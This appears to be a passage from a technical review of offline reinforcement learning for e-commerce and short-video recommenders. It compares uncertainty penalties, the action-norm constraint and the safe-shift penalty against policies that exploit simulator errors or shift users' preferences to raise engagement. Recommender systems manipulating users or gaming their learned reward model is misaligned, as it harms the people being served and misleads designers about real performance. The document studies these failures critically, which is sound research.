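Here ‖a‖ is the norm of the action, μ is the greatest length that still earns the full reward, and ρ sets how quickly the reward falls beyond that. The team used μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1. With these values, a purchase counts as 1 after an action of length 0.01, about 0.67 (1/1.5) after one of length 0.51, and 0.5 after one of length 1.01. If a short action leads to a purchase 10 percent of the time, an action of length 0.51 has to exceed 15 percent in the simulator for training to favor it.

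Unlike the penalty λu, ANC depends only on the action, not on the model's uncertainty. It needs no ensemble, so it takes little compute. But it treats actions of the same length alike, even if the model is right about one and badly wrong about another. It also doesn't account for some customers being harder to predict than others.

Vector length is also an odd measure of novelty. In the released simulator, the action is a set of 27 weights, one for each product attribute, and the engine ranks products by their weighted sums. Multiplying all the weights by ten therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) point out for a similar ranking system in *Impression Allocation for Combating Fraud in E-commerce Via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If Taobao's live engine worked this way too, a real shopper would see the same page with either set of weights. The customer model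 in the 2018 design receives the vector and the page number, not the products, so it could predict different responses to identical pages. A policy could exploit that artifact by lengthening the vector, and ANC would discourage this without making results worse for shoppers. But a short vector could still produce a page unlike anything in the logs, and ANC would not reduce its reward.

### Results with and without the constraint

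Shi and colleagues trained two policies in Virtual Taobao, one with TRPO alone and one with TRPO and ANC, then ran both on the real site. The policy trained with ANC always sold more items and a higher total value of goods. The two policies shared a simulator and a training algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of ANC. It is good evidence that a simple constraint can make a policy trained on simulated people work better on real ones.

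It is less certain why ANC helped. Zhao and colleagues penalized the norm of the action for a different reason, while training a ranking policy to discourage sellers from faking purchases. Without the penalty, the weights grew to about 10,000 and learning stalled, because longer vectors in the same direction gave the same ranking and so the same reward. With the penalty, the weights stayed between −100 and 100, and the policy scored higher in the simulator it was trained in. ANC may have helped partly by making learning easier, and not only by keeping the policy where the customer model was accurate. Comparing both Taobao policies' scores in the simulator with their real sales would help to separate the two explanations. If ANC works by preventing the policy from exploiting errors in the customer model, the policy without it should lose more of its simulated sales on the real site.

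Shi and colleagues lead with a comparison between their reinforcement learning policy and two supervised policies that learned directly from the logs. The first supervised policy imitated actions that had led to purchases. The second was also trained to avoid actions that had not, with a small penalty on the norm of its actions. In live tests, 10.1 percent of the result pages from the reinforcement learning policy led to a purchase, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent for the supervised policies. Revenue rose by more than 2 percent.

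That gain cannot be attributed to ANC alone. The reinforcement learning policy also had a simulator, planned over several pages and used a different training algorithm, and any of these could have produced the improvement. One of the methods it was compared with had a norm penalty too. The gain does show that the whole package worked on real shoppers, which most simulator studies cannot show. *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2022), for example, uses the released simulator for its "online evaluation", so the customers in that evaluation are virtual.

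### What the constraint costs

Shi and colleagues acknowledged that when a new policy stays close to past behavior, "similar policy means little improvement", so a designer has to trade accuracy against improvement. They raised the third question about penalties, how much helpful behavior they block, in 2018 but did not measure the answer.

ANC left the policy enough freedom to beat both supervised methods, so it did not just preserve the old behavior. The random logs probably made this easier. A random policy shows both good and bad rankings, so a new policy can improve a great deal just by choosing the best of them for each shopper. If an engine has shown everyone the same bestsellers for years, its logs contain far fewer rankings to choose from, and the same constraint could block most of the changes that would help. The tests also don't show what longer actions would have achieved. To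 find out, the team would have had to try some of them on live traffic and count how many did well even though the constraint had assigned them a low value.

### IRecGAN: discounting sessions that look unreal

A year later, Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, used a discriminator for the guard itself. Their system, IRecGAN (Interactive Recommender GAN), trains a user model, a recommender and a discriminator together. The discriminator estimates the probability q that a session, with its recommendations, clicks and purchases, came from real users. For an unfinished session, the program simulates several continuations and averages their scores. It then multiplies the simulated reward by the result:

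r_s = q · r̂.

A simulated purchase in a session with q = 0.2 is thus worth 0.2. Unlike ANC, this can catch an implausible response to an ordinary recommendation. The trouble is that the discriminator judges the recommendations along with the responses. In theory, the best possible discriminator gives a session the score

q = P_data / (P_data + P_sim),

where P_data and P_sim are the session's probabilities in the logs and in the simulation. A session that is equally likely in both scores 0.5, and one that is nine times as likely in the simulation scores 0.1. But a new recommender makes some sessions more likely than they were in the logs simply by recommending different things. Those sessions lose reward even if the user model has predicted every click correctly. A manipulative session that is common in the logs can keep a high score.

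IRecGAN also rewards realism even without a purchase. In the experiments, the recommender's reward at each step was q(1 + 3r̂). A familiar step with q = 0.5 and no purchase therefore earns 0.5, more than the 0.4 earned by an unfamiliar step with q = 0.1 and a certain purchase.

Bai and colleagues recognized the danger. They considered doubling q, which would give the correct value if the user model were perfect and the new policy behaved exactly like the old one. They decided against it because it would amplify the user model's errors and too heavily penalize sessions unlike the logs, when they wanted to improve on the old policy.

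Bai and colleagues tested IRecGAN in an artificial environment with 50 items, where it usually collected more reward than its rivals, and on logged shopping sessions. In the second test, each method reordered lists that an earlier recommender had shown, and it did well if it placed the clicked items near the top. With the sessions split by time, precision in the top ten places was 30.1 percent for IRecGAN and 29.5 percent for a version without adversarial training. The difference is small, and it does not isolate the effect of the scaled reward, because adversarial training also changes the user model. This test also gives no credit for a good item that the earlier recommender never showed. Bai and colleagues did not test the system on live users, so the evidence that it prevents exploitation is weaker than the evidence for ANC.

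### Sales and shoppers' interests

The live tests on Taobao measured the value of goods sold, the number of items sold and the share of pages with a purchase, all of which the platform wanted to raise. *Reinforcement Learning to Rank in E-Commerce Search Engine* (2018) sets the reward itself equal to the price paid, and proves that maximizing the total reward without discounting also maximizes expected sales.

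More sales may well mean that shoppers found what they wanted sooner, but they may also mean that the engine learned which shoppers buy on impulse and what to show them. Either could produce the 2 percent rise in revenue. ANC treats them alike, because a ranking that works on impulsive buyers doesn't need an unusually long vector. The tests therefore provide evidence about exploitation of model error, but not about manipulation.

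The simulator could not have shown whether purchases served shoppers' interests. It replaces each customer who leaves with a new one, so a purchase that a customer would regret the next day has no later effect in the simulation. Data from the live site would have been more informative. Zhao and colleagues obtained data from a large e-commerce company that included refund rates and buyers' ratings of product quality, though they left both out of their model, which they built to predict fake purchases. Neither measure fully captures a shopper's interests, but a policy that raised both sales and refunds would have deserved closer examination.

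## Short-video recommendation: the penalty favors what was already popular

The constraint on Taobao measured only the length of an action. Gao and colleagues tested MOPO's own penalty on a model of people who watch short videos. On one of their two datasets, the penalty led the policy to choose videos that viewers watched more fully, but sessions ended sooner and total viewing fell slightly. They attribute this to the Matthew effect. Popular kinds of video have the most data and so the smallest penalty, which leads the policy to recommend them repeatedly. They then added a term that made sessions much longer, though part of that result follows from the hand-written rule that determines when their simulated viewers leave.

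### Pessimism about one recommendation at a time

Earlier work had given good reasons to expect pessimism to help recommenders. Jeunen and Goethals argued for it in *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation* (2021) and extended the argument a year later. They start from the optimizer's curse, which is that choosing the items with the highest estimates tends to select overestimates. Their user model is a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small. Standard formulas give a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each estimate, so the model needs no ensemble. The recommender ranks items by a lower confidence bound, μ − zσ, which has the same form as r̂ − λu, with σ as the uncertainty u and z as the penalty weight λ.

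Jeunen and Goethals tested the rule in a simulated shop. In one setting with 250 products, the earlier recommender had shown users only products they had already looked at. Ranking by the ordinary estimate overstated the click rate more than threefold. The best lower bound removed this overestimate on average and raised actual clicks by 28 percent. Pessimism helped most when there were many products and few logs, and the logs contained little random variation. When the earlier recommender had chosen at random, pessimism barely changed the click rate, because the estimates for all products were about equally uncertain and the ranking stayed much the same.

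Although the shoppers were simulated, this is good evidence that pessimism stops a recommender from choosing items because it overestimates their value. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) applies the idea to ranked lists. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, so computing a separate bound for each list would use the data inefficiently. The method therefore puts lower bounds on the user model's parameters.

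Jeunen and Goethals consider only the immediate response to a recommendation and assume that the recommendation doesn't affect what the user wants next. But in a video session, a fifth cooking video may be less welcome than the first. Gao and colleagues' experiment includes a crude version of this effect.

### Recorded viewers and a penalized user model

To evaluate a new policy, a researcher has to know how users would respond to videos that the old recommender never showed them. The KuaiRec dataset contains the responses of 1,411 users to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so Gao and colleagues could look up the response to almost any recommendation. The reward is the time a user spent watching a video divided by the video's length. This ratio can exceed 1 if the user watches the video more than once.

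KuaiRand contains about 1.2 million randomly chosen recommendations that a platform inserted into the ordinary feeds of 27,285 users. Here the reward is a click. *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a later study that uses the same datasets, reports that these recommendations cover only 0.573 percent of the possible user-video pairs, and that a model trained on them predicts the missing responses. A policy can therefore still score well on KuaiRand by exploiting errors in the model that evaluates it.

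The training data, 12.5 million interactions for KuaiRec and 1.4 million for KuaiRand, came from ordinary recommendations and shared their skew. Gao and colleagues used it to train several copies of DeepFM, a neural network that predicts responses from features of the user and the item, and averaged the copies' predictions to get r̂. The model learns what they call static interests, so its prediction for a cooking video does not fall when the viewer has just seen four others.

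Each network k also predicts a variance σₖ² for the response. If y is the recorded response and f the predicted one, training minimizes the average of

(y − f)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

For a single squared error e², this expression is smallest when σ² = e², so a network learns to predict a large variance where its errors on the logs tend to be large. Gao and colleagues set u to the largest σₖ² and subtract λu from the predicted reward, much as MOPO does.

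The term u is meant to capture both a lack of data and randomness in the responses. But its formula leaves out ensemble disagreement, so, like MOPO's, it can penalize a video with plenty of data just because viewers respond to it differently. A penalty on ensemble disagreement alone might behave differently.

In the evaluation, the policy recommends one video at a time and never repeats a video. If two videos from the same category appear within four recommendations, the session ends. Otherwise, the session ends after 30 recommendations.

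### Better recommendations, shorter sessions

Gao and colleagues first varied λ on KuaiRec. As λ grew, viewers watched more of each recommended video, but more of the recommendations came from dominant categories. These are the most popular categories, which together cover 80 percent of the items in the training data. Twelve of the 31 categories in KuaiRec are dominant, as are 13 of the 46 in KuaiRand.

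The table compares MBPO, which has no penalty, with MOPO and Gao and colleagues' method, DORL (Debiased model-based Offline RL). All three use the same user model. The figures are averages over 200 rounds of training, with 100 test sessions after each round, so they include the early rounds when the policies were still poor.

| Dataset and method | Total reward | Reward per recommendation | Session length | Share from dominant categories |
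|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, MBPO | 12.0 | 0.770 | 15.6 | 0.362 |
| KuaiRec, MOPO | 11.4 | 0.892 | 12.8 | 0.479 |
| KuaiRec, DORL | 20.5 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 0.379 |
| KuaiRand, MBPO | 10.9 | 0.431 | 25.3 | 0.306 |
| KuaiRand, MOPO | 10.9 | 0.437 | 25.0 | 0.343 |
| KuaiRand, DORL | 11.9 | 0.428 | 27.6 | 0.296 |

On KuaiRec, the penalty raised the reward per recommendation by 16 percent but shortened sessions by 18 percent, so total reward fell by only 5 percent. That drop is well within the variation that Gao and colleagues report.

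They attribute both effects to the policy's preference for well-covered videos. Predictions for these videos are more reliable, so fewer recommendations disappoint users. But the videos come from a limited range of categories, so a category soon repeats and the session ends. Twelve dominant categories would be enough to avoid a repeat within four recommendations, so the policy presumably drew on even fewer.

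The higher reward per recommendation fits the claim that the penalty prevents model exploitation, but popularity could also explain it. If most people watch more of the videos in popular categories, recommending those categories more often raises the reward even if the user model was accurate about the other categories. KuaiRec's data can separate the two explanations, because if the penalty prevents exploitation, the gap between predicted and recorded viewing should be smaller for MOPO than for MBPO.

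On KuaiRand, MBPO and MOPO are almost level on every measure except the share from dominant categories, which rises by less than four percentage points. This may be because the best penalty weight on KuaiRand was small. For DORL, Gao and colleagues report an uncertainty weight of 0.01 for KuaiRand and 0.05 for KuaiRec.

A real platform could see a stronger popularity effect than this single round of training produced. Once it deployed the penalized policy, its new logs would contain even less data on unpopular videos. A user model trained on those logs would be less certain about these videos, so the same λ would penalize them more.

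### DORL's reward for varied logs

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the error term G in MOPO's proof, which measures how much one wrong prediction changes the expected total. In recommendation, the user's response determines both the reward and the next state, so they split the bound into two parts:

|G(s, a)| ≤ d₁ + γd_V.

Here d₁ is the error in the predicted response to this video, and d_V is the resulting error in the value of the rest of the session. The user model's uncertainty is a reasonable guide to d₁, but not to d_V. A designer who uses it for all of G may therefore penalize too little when a recommendation makes the rest of the session worse.

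The remedy they propose comes from intuition and not from the bound. If the earlier recommender had shown every video equally often, the logs would give an unbiased picture of what viewers like. DORL therefore adds a bonus in states where the earlier recommender showed many different videos:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ₁u(s, a) + λ₂H(s).

H(s) is the entropy of the next recommendation in the logs, which is high if many videos were about equally likely to come next and low if one video nearly always did. (The original formula also subtracts a constant that doesn't depend on the state.) To estimate H, the program takes the last few videos in the session, finds every place in the logs where the same videos appear consecutively, in any order, and counts which videos came next. It does this for several sequence lengths, adds the entropies and scales the sum to between 0 and 1.

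In an invented example with only four possible next videos, a policy can recommend a bread video or a celebrity clip. After the bread video, the earlier recommender showed each of the four videos 25 percent of the time, so H is 1. After the celebrity clip, it showed one video 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, so H is about 0.12. Suppose the predicted reward is 0.7 for the bread video and 0.8 for the clip, with equal uncertainty. With λ₂ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the total for the bread video is 0.7 now plus a discounted bonus of 0.45 at the next step, or 1.15. The total for the clip is 0.8 plus about 0.05, or 0.85. The policy therefore chooses the bread video, although the viewer would watch slightly less of it.

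H depends only on the state, so it can affect the choice between two videos only through the states they lead to. When Gao and colleagues raised λ₂, sessions got longer and the share of recommended videos from dominant categories fell.

The best λ₂ was 0.05 on KuaiRand and 5 on KuaiRec. At 5, a difference of 0.2 in H counts as much as a video watched to the end, so DORL's large gain on KuaiRec comes from a policy that heavily weights variety in the logs. Gao and colleagues tuned all the methods by grid search in the two test environments, and purely offline learning rules out such tuning. DORL's grid had 121 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂.

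DORL also does little to help new videos. It can lead the policy to less popular parts of the logs, but a video that nobody has seen appears in no logged sequence, so DORL has no counts from which to compute a bonus. The video still gets the uncertainty penalty, and whether it gets any bonus depends on the default the programmer chose.

### Sessions that end by a rule

The rule about repeated categories is a harsh model of boredom, and it applies equally to everyone. A viewer who loves football leaves as soon as she gets a second football video within four recommendations, even if she would have watched it to the end. A policy that varies its categories collects more reward simply because it makes more recommendations before the viewer leaves, and DORL's sessions on KuaiRec come close to the maximum of 30.

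DORL's entire advantage over MBPO in total reward on KuaiRec comes from longer sessions, because its reward per recommendation is practically the same, at 0.767 against MBPO's 0.770. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of recommendations over which the rule checks for repeats. DORL won when this window was longer than three, though other model-based methods could beat it when the window was one. The researchers take this as evidence of robustness, but it also means the ranking of the methods depends on how easily viewers get bored.

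Results without early exits support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues ran the methods on two datasets of ratings, Coat for shopping and Yahoo for music, where every session reached 30 recommendations. On Coat, MBPO and MOPO both scored 71.2 and DORL scored 71.4. On Yahoo, they scored 64.6, 65.5 and 66.4, each with a spread of about two points. The penalty had no clear harm or benefit there. UCB, an older method that favors uncertain items instead of avoiding them, scored slightly higher than all three, with 73.7 on Coat and 66.8 on Yahoo.

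The share from dominant categories also predicts session length poorly. DORL's share on KuaiRec is slightly higher than MBPO's, yet its sessions are 11 recommendations longer. IPS, another method in the comparison, gives more weight to rarely shown items when it trains the user model. Its share was only 0.215, but its sessions averaged 16.7 recommendations. Under the rule, session length depends on whether a category repeats within four recommendations, and a policy can repeat an obscure category as easily as a popular one.

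### What real logs say about repetition

Gao and colleagues based the rule on evidence that repetition puts people off. They examined the full KuaiRand logs, which record 322 million interactions by 27,285 users over a month in 2022. They also examined more than a billion listening events by about 120,000 users of the music site Last.fm. For each user and day, they calculated a repeat rate by dividing the number of viewings by the number of different categories, so someone who watches 20 videos from three categories has a repeat rate of 6.67. For music, they used artists instead of categories. They then checked whether the user came back the next day.

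More active users have higher repeat rates and also return more often, so Gao and colleagues compared users only with others who had watched or listened about as much that day. In nearly all of these groups, users with higher repeat rates were less likely to return. This was true in both datasets, which makes it more credible that repetition matters for real people.

But they adjusted only for activity. People with narrow tastes may have fewer reasons to open the app. A user who is already losing interest may stop exploring and let similar videos play. New users may get a narrow selection because the platform has little data on them, and they often leave anyway. Any of these would produce the same pattern even if repetition drove nobody away. A better test would randomly give some users more varied recommendations and measure how many came back.

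Even if repetition reduces retention, next-day returns in the logs decline gradually as repetition increases. This gives some support for including boredom in the evaluation, but very little for ending a session at the second video from a category. The data also measure repetition rather than popularity. A chess enthusiast who sees only chess videos has a high repeat rate, although chess may be a rare category. Returning the next day is also a form of engagement, and a manipulative series can increase it just as a useful one can.

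### Penalties based on similar viewers

Zhang and colleagues found large errors in the rewards that DORL's user model predicts, and argue that these were a bigger problem than a lack of variety. They also object that the uncertainty estimate comes from the same ensemble, so when the model is wrong about a viewer's tastes, that estimate is likely to be wrong too.

Their method, ROLeR, looks for viewers in the training data who resemble the current one, either in their viewing histories or in the way the user model represents them. It uses their average response as the predicted reward, r̄. The average distance to these neighbors, D, serves as the uncertainty estimate. The policy then trains on

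r̃ = r̄(1 − D) + λ₂H.

If three similar viewers watched 90, 60 and 90 percent of a video, r̄ is 0.8. An average distance of 0.25 reduces r̄ to 0.6 before the entropy bonus.

In this formula, D depends on the viewer and not on the video, so it shrinks the rewards of all videos for a given viewer by the same proportion. It can change the policy's choice only by reducing the weight of predicted viewing relative to the entropy bonus. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues describe the calculation as a weighted average in which closer neighbors count more. That version could change the ranking of videos, because the closest neighbors may like different videos than the other neighbors do.

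Zhang and colleagues also tested each change separately. On Coat, the new rewards alone and the new penalty alone each raised the total from DORL's 71.4 to 72.6, while both together raised it to 76.2. On KuaiRand, the versions with only one change scored 12.5 and 12.7, and the complete method scored 13.5. Adding the new penalty to the new rewards therefore raised the total by about 3.6 points on Coat and less than one on KuaiRand. They attribute most of ROLeR's overall improvement to more accurate rewards and treat the penalty as a complement.

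The form of the penalty also matters. On KuaiRand, subtracting a multiple of D instead of multiplying by 1 − D gave a total of 10.7, lower than DORL's 11.9. The distances were the same in both cases.

*DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, lets both the rewards and the penalty change while the policy trains. A second learned policy, the selector, picks reference viewers who resemble the current viewer but also differ from one another. The program averages the predicted responses of these viewers to get a new reward estimate, and then computes

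u = |r̂_new − r̂_old| / (similarity + diversity).

If the estimate for a video rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the reference viewers score 0.9 for similarity and 0.3 for diversity, u is the change of 0.3 divided by the sum of the two scores, 1.2, which gives 0.25. If the scores were 0.4 and 0.2, u would be 0.5. So a large change is acceptable if the reference viewers are representative.

To measure this penalty's contribution, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with ROLeR's fixed one. The total fell from 35.2 to 32.9 on KuaiRec and from 13.8 to 11.5 on KuaiRand. These drops of about 2.3 points probably overstate the new penalty's value, because the fixed penalty was a poor match for changing rewards. ROLeR itself, with fixed rewards and a fixed penalty, scored 33.2 on KuaiRec and 13.5 on KuaiRand, which is 2.0 and 0.4 points below the full DARLR.

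DARLR's penalty depends on how much an estimate is still changing, so an estimate that settles on the wrong value ends up with no penalty. This can happen if the predictions for all the reference viewers share an error.

The next table gives the KuaiRec results, all with the same rule for ending sessions. The last row is for a policy trained on the true rewards from the test data, which no real designer would have.

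| Method on KuaiRec | Total reward | Reward per recommendation | Session length | Share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 11.4 | 0.892 | 12.8 | 0.479 |
| DORL | 20.5 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 0.379 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 1.229 | 27.0 | 0.444 |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 1.260 | 27.4 | 0.487 |
| Policy trained on true rewards | 36.7 | 1.560 | 23.6 | 0.559 |

Some of ROLeR's lead over DORL comes from other changes. DORL reached 24.4 when it was given a better summary of the viewer's recent history and random starting values for the vectors that represent videos. Most of the remaining lead is in reward per recommendation, which suggests that DORL's policy failed to recommend many videos that people would have watched.

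Popular categories are popular partly because many people like them, so recommending them often doesn't prove that the penalty has blocked something better. In the table, DARLR recommends dominant categories slightly more often than MOPO does, and its sessions are more than twice as long. The policy that knows everyone's true responses recommends them even more often. On KuaiRec, a researcher could directly measure how much the penalty blocks by counting the videos each viewer watched to the end that a policy would have recommended without the penalty but not with it.

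More accurate rewards don't prevent manipulation, though. If a series keeps people watching because of sunk cost, the current viewer's neighbors will have watched a lot of it, and ROLeR will correctly predict that she will do the same.

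## Preference shifts: manipulation that the user model predicts correctly

A policy can learn to manipulate people even when the user model predicts their responses correctly. Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated people in their 2022 work on induced preference shifts. They trained some recommenders directly on the simulated people and others in a user model learned from those people's logs. Comparing the two helps distinguish problems caused by the model's errors from those caused by the reward.

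### Simulated people who adapt to their feeds

Each simulated person's preference u is a direction on a circle, which can be written as an angle, and so is each item x. The engagement from choosing an item is x·u, the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 when the item matches the preference exactly, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The recommender shows a slate, which is a mix of items, and the person picks item x with probability proportional to

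P(x) · e^(βx·u).

Here P(x) is the item's share of the slate, and β sets how reliably people choose what they like. Suppose half of a slate matches a user's preference and the other half is at right angles to it. The user picks a matching item 73 percent of the time with β = 1 and 98 percent of the time with β = 4. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the preference, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. People who prefer content near 270° therefore choose more predictably and engage more, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting preferences toward 270°. The simulated users' preferences start around 130°.

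Their preferences change at every step by a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. People tend to adopt preferences that they expect to bring more engagement, while giving some weight to what they like now. They base this expectation on the latest slate but exaggerate its mix by cubing each item's share. After a slate that is 60 percent one kind of content and 40 percent another, they expect a mix of 77 and 23 percent. A recommender that keeps showing content near 270° can lead people to expect more of it and eventually to prefer it.

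### A user model learned from slates and choices

The logs contain 10,000 sessions of ten steps each. They record the slates and the users' choices but not the users' preferences. In half the data, the earlier recommender chose at random among 72 slates, each concentrated around one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80 percent of the time and one of the concentrated slates the rest of the time.

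Carroll and colleagues trained a small transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, on 7,500 of these sessions. It estimates a probability distribution over the person's next preference from the history so far. The choice rule above turns that distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, and training raises the probability the model gives to the recorded picks. The model therefore has to learn how preferences change to predict choices. To simulate a new recommender, the program draws a choice from the prediction, adds it to the history and repeats.

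The researchers gave the model the choice rule in advance, because inferring both the rule and the preferences from choices alone seemed too hard. This is a strong assumption for real people. On held-out sessions, the model estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true dynamics, and it did fairly well even when its choice rule was somewhat wrong.

### Scoring choices by preferences the designer trusts

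Ordinary engagement rewards a recommender for satisfying tastes that it created, so Carroll and colleagues also judge each choice by the preferences that would result from "safe shifts", which are preference changes that the designer trusts. They use two. In one, the person keeps her initial preference. The other is her natural preference shift, which is meant to be the way her preferences would develop if she could see all the content and fully control how they changed. Nobody can observe this shift, so they approximate it with the changes that would occur under a recommender that picks slates at random.

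For either reference, the distance between the actual shift and the safe one is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

This measures how much better her choices suit her current preferences than the trusted ones. Let e be total engagement by current preferences, e₀ the total for the same choices by initial preferences and eₙ the total by natural preferences. Subtracting both distances, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

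e − ν₁(e − e₀) − ν₂(e − eₙ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)e + ν₁e₀ + ν₂eₙ.

In the experiments, both weights were one third, so the three totals counted equally and the penalized recommender maximized the sum e + e₀ + eₙ.

In an invented example, a woman's initial preference was 130°. With a random feed it would have drifted to 90°, her natural preference, but what the recommender showed her moved it to 230°. She picks an item at 250°. Its engagement is 0.94 by her current preference, −0.50 by her initial one and −0.94 by her natural one, for a sum of −0.50. If her preference had moved only to 120° and she had picked an item there, the values would have been 1, 0.98 and 0.87, for a sum of 2.85. The sums differ widely, but ordinary engagement, which uses only her current preference, is nearly the same in both cases.

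### Manipulation on the true dynamics

The table shows how the recommenders performed on the simulated people. The short-sighted recommender maximizes only the engagement from the next choice, while the others use reinforcement learning to plan over many steps. Each figure is a session total, averaged over 1,000 simulated sessions.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
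|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics, short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| True dynamics, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| True dynamics, safe-shift penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Learned model, safe-shift penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The recommender trained without a penalty on the simulated people themselves produced the highest engagement, 7.49, by concentrating their preferences in one region far from where they began. The items people chose were worth about nothing by their initial preferences. Because the recommender learned from the true dynamics, it had no model error to exploit. An uncertainty estimate that measured the model's true error would be zero for every action here, so the penalized reward r̂ − λu would equal plain engagement for every λ.

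The same thing happened when the recommender was trained on the learned model. It got less engagement than the recommender trained on the true dynamics, and its choices scored even lower by both initial and natural preferences. Model error seems to have made its manipulation less efficient but no less harmful.

The safe-shift penalty raised the score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 on the true dynamics, and from −1.24 to 5.61 in the learned model. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30 percent on the true dynamics and 14 percent in the learned model. A company that earns money from engagement would probably not consider either loss slight.

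Two older studies support the same conclusion. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to polarize simulated users. A crude baseline policy earned a similar reward without relying on polarization, yet repeated training kept converging on the polarizing policy. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) analyzes a model in which seeing content moves people toward it if they like it and away from it if they dislike it. These dynamics reward policies that learn very little about people's preferences and instead change them.

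These results do not show how often real recommenders shift preferences in this way. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment where manipulation increases the recommender's reward, and they say this will not be true of every real setting. Their simulation also does not measure welfare. A recommender that turned an action-film fan into a lover of physics lectures could score just as badly when judged by the user's initial preferences. The experiment shows that the incentive to shift preferences can exist without model error, but calling the result manipulation requires judging that people did not want to change in this way.

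### Estimated and true scores

A real company could not look up anyone's true preferences, so it would also have to use the learned model to judge the recommenders. The next table compares the model's estimates with the true scores for the two recommenders trained in that model.

| Measure | No penalty, estimated | No penalty, true | Safe-shift penalty, estimated | Safe-shift penalty, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
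| Engagement | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| By initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| By natural preferences | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The model estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at more than twice its true value, but the details don't fit model exploitation. That recommender optimized only engagement, which the model estimated almost correctly. Most of the gap comes from the score by natural preferences, which was not part of the recommender's reward, so the error did not increase that reward. The penalized recommender did optimize the whole sum, and the model slightly underestimated it.

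The learned model estimated the score by natural preferences of the recommender trained on the true dynamics without a penalty at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. This error is almost as large as the one in the table, but the recommender never interacted with the learned model, so it cannot have exploited that model. A more likely explanation for the error is that the model is poor at estimating what a person would have preferred under a different recommender. Carroll and colleagues found that it was generally less accurate at this than at predicting future preferences.

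The model's errors about engagement were mostly underestimates. It predicted an engagement of 5.58 for the recommender trained on the true dynamics, which actually achieved 7.49. Training in the model therefore missed the most effective manipulation and produced one whose engagement the model predicted correctly. Better data would correct the underestimate, and training could then find the more effective manipulation.

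The estimates did rank the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, which Carroll and colleagues count as initial evidence that the method could work without access to true preferences. But a designer who looked only at the unpenalized recommender's natural-preference score, 1.48, would have concluded that it was fairly harmless.

The engagement figures also give a rough estimate of an uncertainty penalty's effect. If u had equaled the actual error in each recommender's total engagement, the penalty would have been 0.09λ for the manipulative recommender and 0.30λ for the penalized one, so increasing λ would have widened the manipulative recommender's lead. A real penalty could behave differently, because errors at single steps may cancel in these totals and ensemble disagreement may differ from actual error. But to reverse the ranking, the penalty would have to be at least 0.71 larger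 for the manipulative recommender than for the other, for reasons unrelated to how wrong the engagement estimates were.

### Distance from the logs and distance from trusted changes

Both penalties encourage caution, but an uncertainty penalty depends on distance from the logs, while the safe-shift penalty depends on how far a person's preferences move from changes the designer trusts.

A widely watched series that leaves people craving more of it can receive a small uncertainty penalty but a large safe-shift penalty. A new course that suits the user's existing tastes can receive a large uncertainty penalty but a small safe-shift penalty. Both penalties may be large for a course that sparks an interest the user would never have found through a random feed. The safe-shift penalty gives no general protection against simulator artifacts, since a model can wrongly predict hours of viewing without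 predicting any change of taste.

A penalty on preference shifts also misses some manipulation. If a shopper has always bought on impulse, her choices will suggest that she prefers those purchases. A search engine that exploits her impulsiveness doesn't shift her preferences, so the penalty doesn't detect this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that by "preference" they mean only whatever drives behavior at the moment, and that this does not capture long-term preferences well.

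In their experiment, the six slates available to the new recommenders appear to be among the 72 in the logs, so a penalty on unfamiliar slates would have done little. A policy can still influence people by combining familiar steps, as experiments with a cooking game also show. If the earlier recommender drew a fresh slate at every step, its logs contain hardly any sessions that repeatedly push toward 270°. The members of an ensemble might disagree about where such a session leads, and the penalty might then discourage it. This protection would last only while such sessions were rare. A platform that had run an engagement-maximizing recommender for a year would have plenty of data on them, and the penalty would shrink.

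MOPO and DORL estimate uncertainty from predicted variation, which includes randomness in people's choices. Manipulation makes people less random in this environment, so this kind of penalty would strengthen the incentive to manipulate them. For the earlier slate, half of which matches the woman's preference, her expected engagement is 0.73 with β = 1 and 0.98 with β = 4, and the standard deviations are 0.44 and 0.13. Subtracting the standard deviation, with λ = 1, leaves 0.29 and 0.85, so the advantage of moving her to the predictable region grows from 0.25 to 0.56. Ensemble disagreement would avoid the problem if the logs covered both regions equally well.

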